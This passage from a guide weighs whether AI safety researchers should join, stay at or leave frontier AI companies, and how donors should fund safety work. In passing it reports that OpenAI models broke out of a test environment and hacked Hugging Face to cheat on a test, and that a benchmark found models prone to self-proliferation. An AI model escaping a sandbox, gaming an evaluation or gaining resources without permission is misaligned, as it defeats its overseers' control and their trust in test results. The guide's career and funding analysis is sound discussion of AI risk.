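A researcher can check most projects by asking who would use the result. A method for tracing a model's bad behaviour to particular training data would help safety researchers, but engineers would probably use it more often to choose data that makes models better. Whatever its title, a project probably isn't safety work if she can't name anyone who would use its result to reduce a danger.

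She should also ask whether companies would pay for the work anyway. They have good reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, so her work on that problem would mostly replace someone else's. They have less reason to study failures that will appear only in much more capable models, or harms that fall mainly on people who aren't their customers.

Whether the project removes an obstacle to deployment also matters. Few people would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injured children. Making the robot safe is good, even if millions of people then buy it. But if a researcher prevents only the injuries that show up in testing, the company may sell millions of robots that still have a rarer and more serious fault. A project that removes the visible symptoms of a problem therefore needs more scrutiny than one that reveals a hidden problem.

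Finally, before she starts, she should decide what finding would show that the project had gone wrong. Christiano could have written down in 2017 that debate should work on models of a certain size by a certain date. Missing that target would have given him a reason to reconsider much earlier, whereas no result can contradict a vague hope that the work will be useful some day.

Suppose the researcher is considering spending a year adding scenarios to *PropensityBench*. Independent testers could use them to compare models before release, and companies could use them to learn which kinds of training make agents more dangerous. A company could also train its models on the scenarios until they behaved well on the test but no better anywhere else.

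Companies would probably pay for some of this work. *PropensityBench* found that models were consistently more prone to dangerous actions in cybersecurity and self-proliferation, where an AI system spreads copies of itself or gains resources without permission. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into computer systems, so companies already have a reason to prevent that. They are less likely to lose sales over self-proliferation, so she would add more by concentrating on it. The low correlation between these tendencies and capability also suggests that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

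The project could help a company release an agent sooner if a good score reassured its customers or a regulator. This would be harmful if the score was misleading. She could reduce the danger by keeping a third of the new scenarios secret, so that companies couldn't train on them, and by reporting the failures she found as well as the overall score.

She could then plan to stop or redesign the project if any of three things happened. The first is that the scores had a correlation above 40% with capability across at least 20 models. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. The second is that a model did well on the public scenarios but much worse on the secret ones. The third is that a year passed in which companies quoted the scores in their announcements but none of them changed or delayed a model because of a bad result. Otherwise, she could continue with little worry about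 spillover, because it is hard to see how scenarios like these would make AI models much more powerful.

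## Researchers at AI companies: stay, change role or leave

Suppose the researcher accepted the company's offer two years ago and has been making training cheaper since. She is now used to her salary, likes her colleagues and has shares she can't sell yet. She has also worked with models that nobody outside the company has seen. The arguments for safety work are the same as when she joined, but she has more to lose by acting on them, and she may be able to do things inside the company that an outsider can't.

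### Capabilities staff and safety staff

When a capabilities researcher leaves, the company soon replaces most of her work. By the earlier estimate, she delays AI by about a minute for each year she stays away, so her decision depends mainly on what else she could do with her time. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses work that was making its models safer. His departure can therefore do harm unless his successor is as good or he is more useful elsewhere.

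In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career review for 80,000 Hours, Koehler (2023) argued that the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, including jobs outside research and engineering. A worried recruiter or accountant therefore can't assume that his job is harmless because he never trains a model. Some roles, such as alignment research, may be exceptions.

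The capabilities researcher could also ask for a transfer to a safety team. Nearly all the benefit of moving comes from adding a person to safety work, so she can get it without resigning, and keep her pay and her knowledge of the company's systems. But a transfer adds a person only if the safety team grows. If the team's size is fixed and she takes a post that a good outside applicant would have filled, the gain to safety work is only the difference between what she and the applicant would contribute. Before she moves, she should find out whether the post is new.

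### Three decisions in 2026

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He resigned on 8 September 2026. He gave his reasons in TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, saying that progress was obviously speeding up and that AI systems were "not under control". That summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Coxon told TIME that he definitely regretted his own work on the technology, though the world had looked very different three years earlier.

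He objected to the race more than to either company's conduct. According to Queally (2026), he had joined Anthropic for its safety efforts and found them earnest, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI as powerful as the systems he feared. He told Axios (*Scoop*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Moving to another team would not have resolved this objection, since Anthropic would still have been racing.

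Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about ten days before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. He thinks just holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. But he doubts politicians will restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", because a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants to show that independent checks are possible.

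So Benton kept doing the same kind of work but changed who would see the results. METR's later assessment of Anthropic is a good example of what an outside evaluator can tell the public, and also of the limits, because Anthropic removed some evidence from it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly answered Coxon's post while still in his job. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

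Hubinger did not argue in that reply that staying was right, but his other statements suggest why he might think so. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he stressed that current models present relatively low risk and that he worried about AI improving itself sooner than expected. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". If the hard part of alignment is still ahead, there is time for research, and a company with the newest models is a natural place to do it. Hubinger has also written on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thinks Anthropic is very good, and told readers to take into account that he works there.

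All three think the danger is serious, so knowing its probability isn't enough to choose between them. Whether a 10% risk is a reason to stay or leave depends on whether the researcher's work at the company lowers or raises that risk.

### Bengio's call to leave, and the case for staying

A month after Coxon resigned, Bengio addressed his open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said the companies' leaders had often spoken about the risk but had not done enough about it, and he didn't expect sufficient regulation in time. He concluded that people who truly prioritise safety should leave. He has an interest in their decision, because he wants some of them to join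 organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design.

Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly that staff have "vastly more information and resources than the public does" to bring about change. This is a large concession because companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future ones months in advance. If a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, the company can delay the release, whereas an outsider may not find the fault until millions of people are using the model.

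But employees don't all get the same access. Some told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that they had little more than academics do. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff that reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. He thought it affected which projects people were willing to start. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that argues against taking these jobs, adds that a contract may prevent an employee from taking an important safety insight to another organisation. A safety researcher deciding whether to stay should count as benefits only the access they use and the findings somebody acts on.

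Most of the published case for staying is older than Bengio's letter. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours revised its career review of jobs at frontier AI companies because events of the previous year had made it more concerned about them. The Effective Altruism Forum version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, sums up its view as "it's complicated" because the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. The version on 80,000 Hours' own site, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, still calls such a job "an important option to consider" for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, but warns that the impact is hard to assess. 80,000 Hours' newer guide, *What should you do next?*, treats people who work at frontier AI companies, or expect to soon, as a separate group of readers.

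Some safety work can hardly be done outside AI companies. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Only Anthropic can train Claude to behave differently, though outsiders can write about how it should behave. Carlsmith explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, after showing the post to communications staff at both organisations. Although he was speaking only for himself, this precaution suggests how carefully employees have to speak.

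Bengio's advice to leave suits capabilities staff better than safety staff. Both groups have information and resources, but a researcher who makes training cheaper isn't using them to make anything safer. If one safety researcher leaves, the others can take over some of his work. But Bengio gives the same advice to all of them, and if they all follow it, the company may train its next model with nobody whose job is to look for dangers. Losing its whole safety team might embarrass the company into slowing down, or it might hire replacements who worry less about safety.

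### Would someone less careful take the post?

Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped in the race. They believe that if they resign, "less conscientious people" will fill their posts, but that if they stay, they may be helping to cause a disaster. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973, in which George, a chemist who needs work, can get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly.

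For the argument to work, the company must fill the post, the replacement must be less careful, and care must make a difference in that job. Suppose a researcher's work does one unit of harm a year. If *f* is the chance that the company fills her post and *r* is the share of her work that a replacement would do, then staying does less harm than leaving only if the replacement's work is more than

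**1 ÷ (*f* × *r*)**

times as harmful as hers, for the same amount of work.

| Chance that the company fills the post | Share of her work the replacement does | How many times as harmful the replacement's work must be |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 |

The numbers are always above one because the company chose her over the next applicant, presumably expecting her to get more done. For the researcher who makes training cheaper, even 1.1 is too high. A method that cuts training costs by a tenth speeds up AI by the same amount whether a worried or a reckless researcher discovers it, so her successor's character hardly matters. It matters much more if she decides when a model is ready for release or can halt a training run when something looks wrong.

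Even where the argument is sound, it doesn't justify every job. It covers only the choice between staying and leaving to do nothing else. If a careful manager prevents two units of harm a year by staying but could do five units of good at a nonprofit, he should leave, even though a worse manager will replace him. The argument also makes George a means of keeping the other chemist out of the laboratory. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be making the weapons, whatever the other chemist would have done. Finally, someone who joins a company to restrain it may after five years think much as her colleagues do, and she is badly placed to notice the change.

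Companies make the same argument about one another. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also listed fear of "less responsible" competitors among the reasons companies keep building. Bengio points out that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. At most one of these claims can be true, so most employees who rely on this argument must be mistaken about their own company.

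Safety work depends heavily on how careful the person doing it is. A tester who plays down a bad result may be worse than no tester, because the company can then point to a clean report. But a careless replacement is less likely in a safety job than in other roles, since most people who apply for safety jobs are worried about AI. Inexperience is a more likely problem.

It also matters where the replacement comes from. Suppose a safety researcher does 10 units of useful work a year at the company and could do 6 at a new post in a nonprofit. If he leaves, there is a 75% chance that the company hires someone who does 8. If that person would come from outside the field, his leaving raises the expected total from 10 to 12. If she would come from another safety job where she does 5 units, their expected combined total falls from 15 to about 13. These figures are invented, but a researcher can often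 guess whom his manager would try to hire first.

### What followed Coxon's departure

A researcher's departure can matter because of the lost labour, the public attention it attracts, its effect on colleagues, and what the researcher does next. In Coxon's case, the lost labour mattered least. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* concluded that one researcher's exit would not stop any of the companies from building more capable models, which agrees with the arithmetic.

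Coxon's post got more than 100 million views overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

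It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares his post with similar earlier warnings. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. The public had since turned against data centres, and by September large majorities opposed having one nearby. The Hugging Face incident had already alarmed Washington, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg also describes research on cascades, in which people come to believe a claim partly because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he is right.

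He also did not cause the companies' precautions that summer, because OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work to investigate the incidents before he resigned. On 28 August, OpenAI had also begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, but that decision came too early to be evidence for or against his influence.

Coxon's effect on colleagues is easier to trace. Before he left, he discussed the decision with many of them and found an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accepted the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Hubinger's statement was a direct reply to Coxon's post. Marks also responded, writing that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026). Benton had already left, but Coxon's departure made him want to say more about his reasons. A month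 later, Bengio quoted Coxon's description of this fatalism in his own appeal.

They may have taken him more seriously because leaving cost him money. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public. Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Coxon still had a financial interest in AI through his OpenAI shares, but he had no reason to talk up Anthropic's value.

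Some journalists thought he had wasted the attention. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he produced no documents, named no project that someone could shut down and proposed no law. When a friend asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, she could find no answer in the post. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that public fear without specifics would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that the researcher had revealed no wrongdoing by either company.

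The complaint about remedies is partly unfair. Coxon told TIME that leading companies should at least agree not to accelerate the use of AI to build its successors. He also suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. But neither proposal gives an ordinary reader much to do, and the complaint about evidence is still fair. A public warning is more useful if it describes one practice that the person saw and that the law and her contract let her reveal, along with one change that would fix it. Forlini acknowledges that a vague post may encourage other employees to speak, because it sets a standard they can easily meet.

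Someone who hopes to repeat Coxon's success will probably get an audience more like Sharma's. That is a good reason to leave mainly for the work that comes next, as Benton did. Coxon's plans were less settled, but he hoped to do something like the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop. Rotblat's work after he left the bomb project probably mattered more than his leaving, and the same may be true of Coxon.

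### What many employees can do together

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. By September it had more than 1,300 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

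The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Most signatories therefore risked very little. Their signatures show that many people at rival companies would consider a rule that bound everyone, but they don't show what those people would give up for safety.

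A joint commitment partly answers the argument from weakness. A company can replace one researcher in a month, but it can't easily replace a thousand experienced people at once. Even so, the lost labour would be modest. If 1,171 of the 50,000 capabilities workers assumed earlier walked out, and the companies could replace only half of their work, each year's progress would take about four days longer. An agreement that held every company to 90% of its former pace would add about 41 days. The main advantage of acting together is that it could change the rules for all the companies, which scattered resignations would not do, however many there were.

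The other obstacle is competition between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same kind of dilemma that might keep Allison and Bettina in their favourite causes. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. If each company would still prefer to race while the others held back, outsiders have to check that they all keep their promises. That is why the signatories asked for tools before asking for a slowdown.

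The companies' leaders may be in a more hopeful position. If they really fear the technology, each might prefer a joint slowdown even to winning the race, and keep racing only because they expect the others to. In that case, knowing what the others want would remove much of the obstacle to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish such "common knowledge", and urged companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. In an earlier letter about military AI, Google and OpenAI employees similarly wrote that officials' attempts to divide the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

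Even companies willing to restrain themselves face obstacles. Benton is optimistic that people can build the technical tools to manage the pace of AI, but notes that companies agreeing to joint restraint would currently risk liability under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. American companies and policymakers also fear that China would overtake them if they held back, so a purely American agreement might not last.

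One more signature adds less than 0.1% to the total, so an individual can still feel she has little influence. But signing takes a few minutes and doesn't require her to quit. Someone who persuades fifty colleagues, or works out how one company could verify another's training runs, contributes far more. Employees could also make a conditional pledge, for example to refuse to work on AI that designs its own successors once half the researchers at each leading company have promised the same. Nobody would have to act alone, and the organisers would learn how many people were willing.

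### Questions to ask, in order

For someone in capabilities work:

1. Does care make a difference in her job? If she only makes models stronger or cheaper, she can stop worrying that a less careful person would replace her.
2. Is there safety work that she could do well? If so, she should look for a post that would otherwise stay empty, inside the company or outside it, and compare how much use each employer would make of her results.
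3. If there isn't, what would she do after leaving? Leaving for unrelated work slows AI by very little, so she should judge the new job mostly on its own merits, along with her wish not to take part.
4. Could she achieve more with others before she goes? She may find it easier to organise a joint statement or pledge while she still works there.
5. Would she make the same choice if her shares were worth nothing? If not, she should at least admit that she is staying for the money, and decide how much of it to give away.

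For someone in safety work:

1. What did the company change in the past year because of his work? A delayed release or a repaired model is a good answer. A paper that made customers feel safer is a poor one.
2. Did he need inside access to achieve it? If he could have done the same work from outside, he might prefer an employer that lets him publish bad results.
3. Who would replace him, and what is that person doing now? He should worry more about leaving if the likely successor would soften bad news or would have to abandon equally useful work elsewhere.
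4. What would make him leave? He could write down two or three events, such as the company releasing a model over his team's documented objections, and give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.
5. Where would he go? If another organisation would use his skills nearly as well and let him tell the public what he finds, he has a good reason to move before any of those events happens.

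## Donors: where to put money and how much it moves

The donor, who has $100,000 in this example, still has to choose between paying the tester's salary and giving to the malaria charity. His decision is easier than the researcher's in one way, because he can switch causes without retraining. He can support safety this year and malaria the next, or split the gift between them. But if he turns down a grant, another funder's $100,000 will pay the same salary, whereas a researcher who turns down a job may be replaced by a worse tester. The difference his gift makes therefore depends a good deal on how other people react to it.

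### What a gift does to a field

In *Contributing to tech progress*, Christiano (2013) considered how a philanthropist could speed up technology, for example by subsidising academic research or offering prizes. He was writing about progress in general, but two of the problems he raised also apply to safety work. Grants for one kind of research raise the cost of hiring researchers and draw them away from other fields. They also use up the most attractive problems, because researchers tackle those first.

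Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each cost $150,000 a year, and a funder adds $15 million, hoping to hire 100 more. If a 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more people, competition among employers raises the cost of a researcher to about $157,300, and the field grows by 49 people instead of 100. About $7.3 million of the gift goes to raises for existing researchers.

This also applies to small donors. A $100,000 gift would raise pay by only about $50 per person a year, which nobody would notice, but across 1,000 people that adds up to about $50,000, or half the gift.

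The raises aren't entirely wasted, since they may stop people leaving for an AI company. The funder also gets a small bonus if the new people come from capabilities work, but if they come from research on preventing pandemics, he has partly paid to move effort from one danger to another.

The price effect may be weaker in AI safety than in this example. AI companies employ far more researchers than safety nonprofits do, so they largely set the going rate. A nonprofit that can match that rate might hire quite a few people without raising it much. If a 1% rise in pay attracted 3% more people, three-quarters of the gift would pay for new researchers. But the going rate is high. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving describes encouraging the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for top people.

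The loss from using up easy problems is harder to see because the grant looks like a success. Suppose a field has four problems that cost $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million to solve, and other funders will spend $6 million on the cheapest ones, enough to solve the first three. If a donor spends $1 million to solve the cheapest problem, the other funders can solve the next two for $5 million and put their remaining $1 million toward the fourth, covering a quarter of its cost. The net effect of the donor's grant is therefore a quarter of the fourth problem, even though the grant itself solved a whole one.

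Christiano adds that the remaining problems may attract fewer researchers, because people prefer to work on promising ones. But he also says that solving a problem that holds up many others makes the rest easier, and that a well-funded field becomes more visible and prestigious. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger says the benefits of early grants have compounded especially strongly in AI safety, where the organisation began by paying for training and new research centres. This is plausible for a field that hardly existed in 2015, though a funder has an interest in believing it.

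Displacement happens when a gift frees another funder's money for something else. Suppose a nonprofit needs $1 million and a foundation has decided to cover whatever it can't raise elsewhere. A donor gives $200,000, so the foundation pays $800,000 and spends the other $200,000 on its next choice. If that choice does 60% as much good per dollar, the donor's gift does only 60% as much good as it seems to.

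A gift can also bring in money from other donors. When the grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons started in July 2026, Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to AI safety, offered it $10 million on condition that other funders gave $10 million too. Until they had given that much, each dollar they gave could bring in up to a dollar from Tallinn.

### One cause or several

In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) argued that a person who cares about the recipients should give everything to the single cause he finds most worthy. His example is a donor who plans to support both CARE, which fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society. If the donor chose CARE for his first gift, learning that a stranger had also given to CARE wouldn't make him switch to the American Cancer Society. His own first gift does no more to end hunger than the stranger's did, so his second gift should go to CARE too.

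People find it odd to give to only one charity because they know they should spread their savings. *Charitable Diversity*, a 2007 blog post, quotes Landsburg's answer that buying some Microsoft shares substantially reduces the problem of owning no technology shares, so the investor can move on to other goals. But after a gift to CARE, hunger is about as large a problem as before.

The mathematics is short. If one more dollar does *A* units of good at one charity and *B* at another, small gifts of *a* and *b* dollars do about

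***aA* + *bB***

units of good. When *a* + *b* is fixed and *A* is larger than *B*, the total is highest when *b* is zero, however small the difference between the charities.

This works only while the gift is too small to change *A*. Suppose *A* is 10 and *B* is 9.9, and *A* falls by about 1% for each 1% increase in the first charity's budget. If that budget is $100 million, a donor can give about $1 million before the second charity becomes the better choice. If the budget is $500,000, that point comes after about $5,000. Many AI safety organisations are small, so someone with $100,000 to give isn't always a small donor in Landsburg's sense. But if the nonprofit needs the full salary to employ the tester, the donor has a reason to fund the whole post before giving anything elsewhere.

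Econlib (2008) makes an exception to the advice to give only to the most important cause. It exempts people who are both extremely wealthy and extremely generous, because only they can give enough to make that cause the second most important. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is in that position and funds about a dozen causes. A thousand ordinary donors who follow the same advice can have the same effect without noticing, so each should ask how much room for more funding the top charity still has.

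Replying to Landsburg in *On giving to charity*, Salmon objects that people don't have a fixed amount to give. A person moved by two appeals may give to both and spend less on himself, in which case the first charity loses nothing. That seems right as a description of how people behave, but it is less useful to a donor who has already set aside $100,000 to give.

Uncertainty is a weaker reason to spread donations than it first appears. Splitting a gift between two risky projects makes it less likely that the donor will achieve nothing, but it doesn't raise the amount of good he can expect. Splitting helps more if he can learn from the results. Suppose three projects each have an even chance of doing either 10 units of good per $1,000 or only 2. If he puts $100,000 into one of them, he can expect 600 units. He could instead give two of them $10,000 each and see how they do. If he then puts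 the other $80,000 into a good one, or into the untried project if neither is good, he can expect 840 units, with most of his money still going to one project. The benefit depends on being able to tell good safety research from bad within a year or so, which is often difficult.

### How much money there is in 2026

The amounts in the table come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Many are best guesses based on public information.

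| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Commitments, some lasting several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate, since the foundation hasn't listed its AI safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target it has since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give, across all its causes |
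| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | A plan, with over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its main grant round, mostly for AI risk |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | An estimate |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | A mixture of estimates and totals for part of the year |
| Total | about $570m | about $1,850m | Includes some double counting |

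Giving has therefore roughly tripled in a year. Coefficient's own figures show a similar rise, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient's figures cover technical safety, security and efforts to build the field. But Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 comes from the public records of two of Coefficient's funds.

The funders are less independent of one another than the table suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and helped fund Lightcone's. A nonprofit that looks for a second funder to avoid relying on Coefficient may well end up with more of Moskovitz's money.

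The total comes to $1.4 million for each of the about 1,300 safety workers extrapolated earlier for 2026. Some of that money will be spent over several years, including Coefficient's $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution and its $68 million for Epoch AI, and some will buy computing power. Still, the figure suggests that funding has grown faster than the number of people who can use it, and Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

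Funders are short of staff too. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient said that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If it hires one fewer grantmaker, Coefficient said, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

Public money is harder to add up because governments often pool it with private gifts. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised money to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is developing an AI system to monitor and restrain other AI agents. LawZero (2026) described the commitment as up to 300 million Canadian dollars, while Bengio described it as more than $200 million, with a plan to secure billions more. If LawZero receives the full commitment, the two governments will have given it more than a tenth of the total in the table.

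The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Hemmadi reported in February that LawZero hoped to grow to over 200 staff (*Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). LawZero will presumably compete with other safety organisations for some of those staff.

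The UK's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Contributors include charities and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Canada joined in 2025. According to the Government of Canada (2025), researchers can each get up to 1.8 million Canadian dollars and computing power that universities can rarely afford.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is still far below what companies spend on AI itself. Even Habryka's lower figure for AI investment in 2023, $200 billion, is more than 100 times the giving expected for safety in 2026, and the companies have grown much larger since 2023. This comparison leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams.

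### What $100,000 buys

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, is advertising fellowships for 2027 at $160,000, with AI alignment among the priority subjects. At that price, $100,000 would pay for seven and a half months of one researcher's time, or less if the donor also had to cover computing and supervision.

Helping people enter the field is cheaper per person. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety, had made 95 career-transition grants by November 2026, totaling $5.65 million, or about $59,500 each. The donor could pay for one or two, though some recipients would have changed careers anyway.

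The next table returns to the researcher at $160,000 and supposes that half the gift displaces other money.

| What happens to the $100,000 | Researcher time added |
|---|---|
| All of it pays for extra work | 7.5 months |
| Half displaces money that moves to safety work 60% as useful | The equivalent of 6 months |
| Half displaces money that leaves AI safety | 3.75 months |
| The same, and half of what remains goes into higher pay | 1.9 months |

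The donor can use this to compare the nonprofit with the malaria charity. On the earlier, fairly hopeful assumptions, a year of one person's safety work was worth about 9,000 expected lives, after allowing for a 50% chance that someone equally good would have taken the post. At that rate, the last row would be worth about 2,800 expected lives. If the malaria charity saves a life for every $5,000 (an assumed figure), his $100,000 would save 20 people. Even if the safety estimate were 100 times too high, giving to the nonprofit would still save more lives in expectation.

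Estimates of how much a donation to safety research reduces the risk could be badly wrong, because nobody has measured how quickly the research reduces it. Researchers have tested bednets in large trials, so a donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped somebody should choose a malaria charity that distributes them.

If he chooses safety, he can try to limit displacement. He should ask the nonprofit who else is considering the grant and what it will do if he says no. He could also promise to pay the tester's salary only if no other funder has agreed to by a certain date. This would delay the hiring, so the date should be soon.

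A donation's effect also depends on whether the displaced funder is short of money or time. If it has more money than time, as Coefficient seems to, freeing $50,000 of its money achieves very little for now. The donor would do better to find projects its staff haven't had time to examine. When a commenter on Coefficient's recruiting post named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, a grantmaker replied with several reasons why good groups can still lack money. Some want a wider range of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is scarcer. Others are waiting for a review, or have recently found new uses for money but won't be reviewed again for months. Some could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard.

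The donor could also fund very small projects. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a new platform whose founders chose to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000 because they thought large funders couldn't serve that range. Its first round received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. At the round's average grant of about $30,000, the donor could have funded three of them.

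Some small grants have led to much larger ones. In August 2023, four people with budgets to give away through Manifund put $143,000 into starting Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which has now received Coefficient's $160 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) uses this case to ask for donations, so it shows how well an early grant can turn out, not how well such grants usually do. The researchers also deserve some of the credit, and they might have found the first $143,000 elsewhere.

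### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, to be paid over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that mostly did research to advance AI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, began overseeing its safety and governance work.

According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy made the grant more for the partnership with OpenAI than for what the money would fund. It expected that safety work would need support from leading AI research organisations, and thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research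 and the study of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy considered the danger of speeding up AI. In an earlier conversation that it summarised, Christiano said he was highly uncertain whether faster AI would raise the risk of extinction overall. Beckstead's 2015 model had led to a similar conclusion. Christiano also thought a new funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by making the field more careful, even if it paid for research that might speed up advanced AI.

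The size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI surprised people. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). Hoffman calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money meant little to OpenAI and that its real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project.

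Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important. Later critics say Open Philanthropy helped make it important, and that OpenAI then sped up AI development and started a race. One commenter on the 2026 recruiting post thought the grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" with hindsight and wanted a public review of what went wrong. Karnofsky has since agreed that, all else equal, faster AI leaves less time to prepare.

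Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI already existed and its wealthy backers had pledged up to $1 billion. They say that without the $30 million, OpenAI would probably have raised money from investors a little sooner, or its other donors would have given more. If so, the grant hardly sped up AI.

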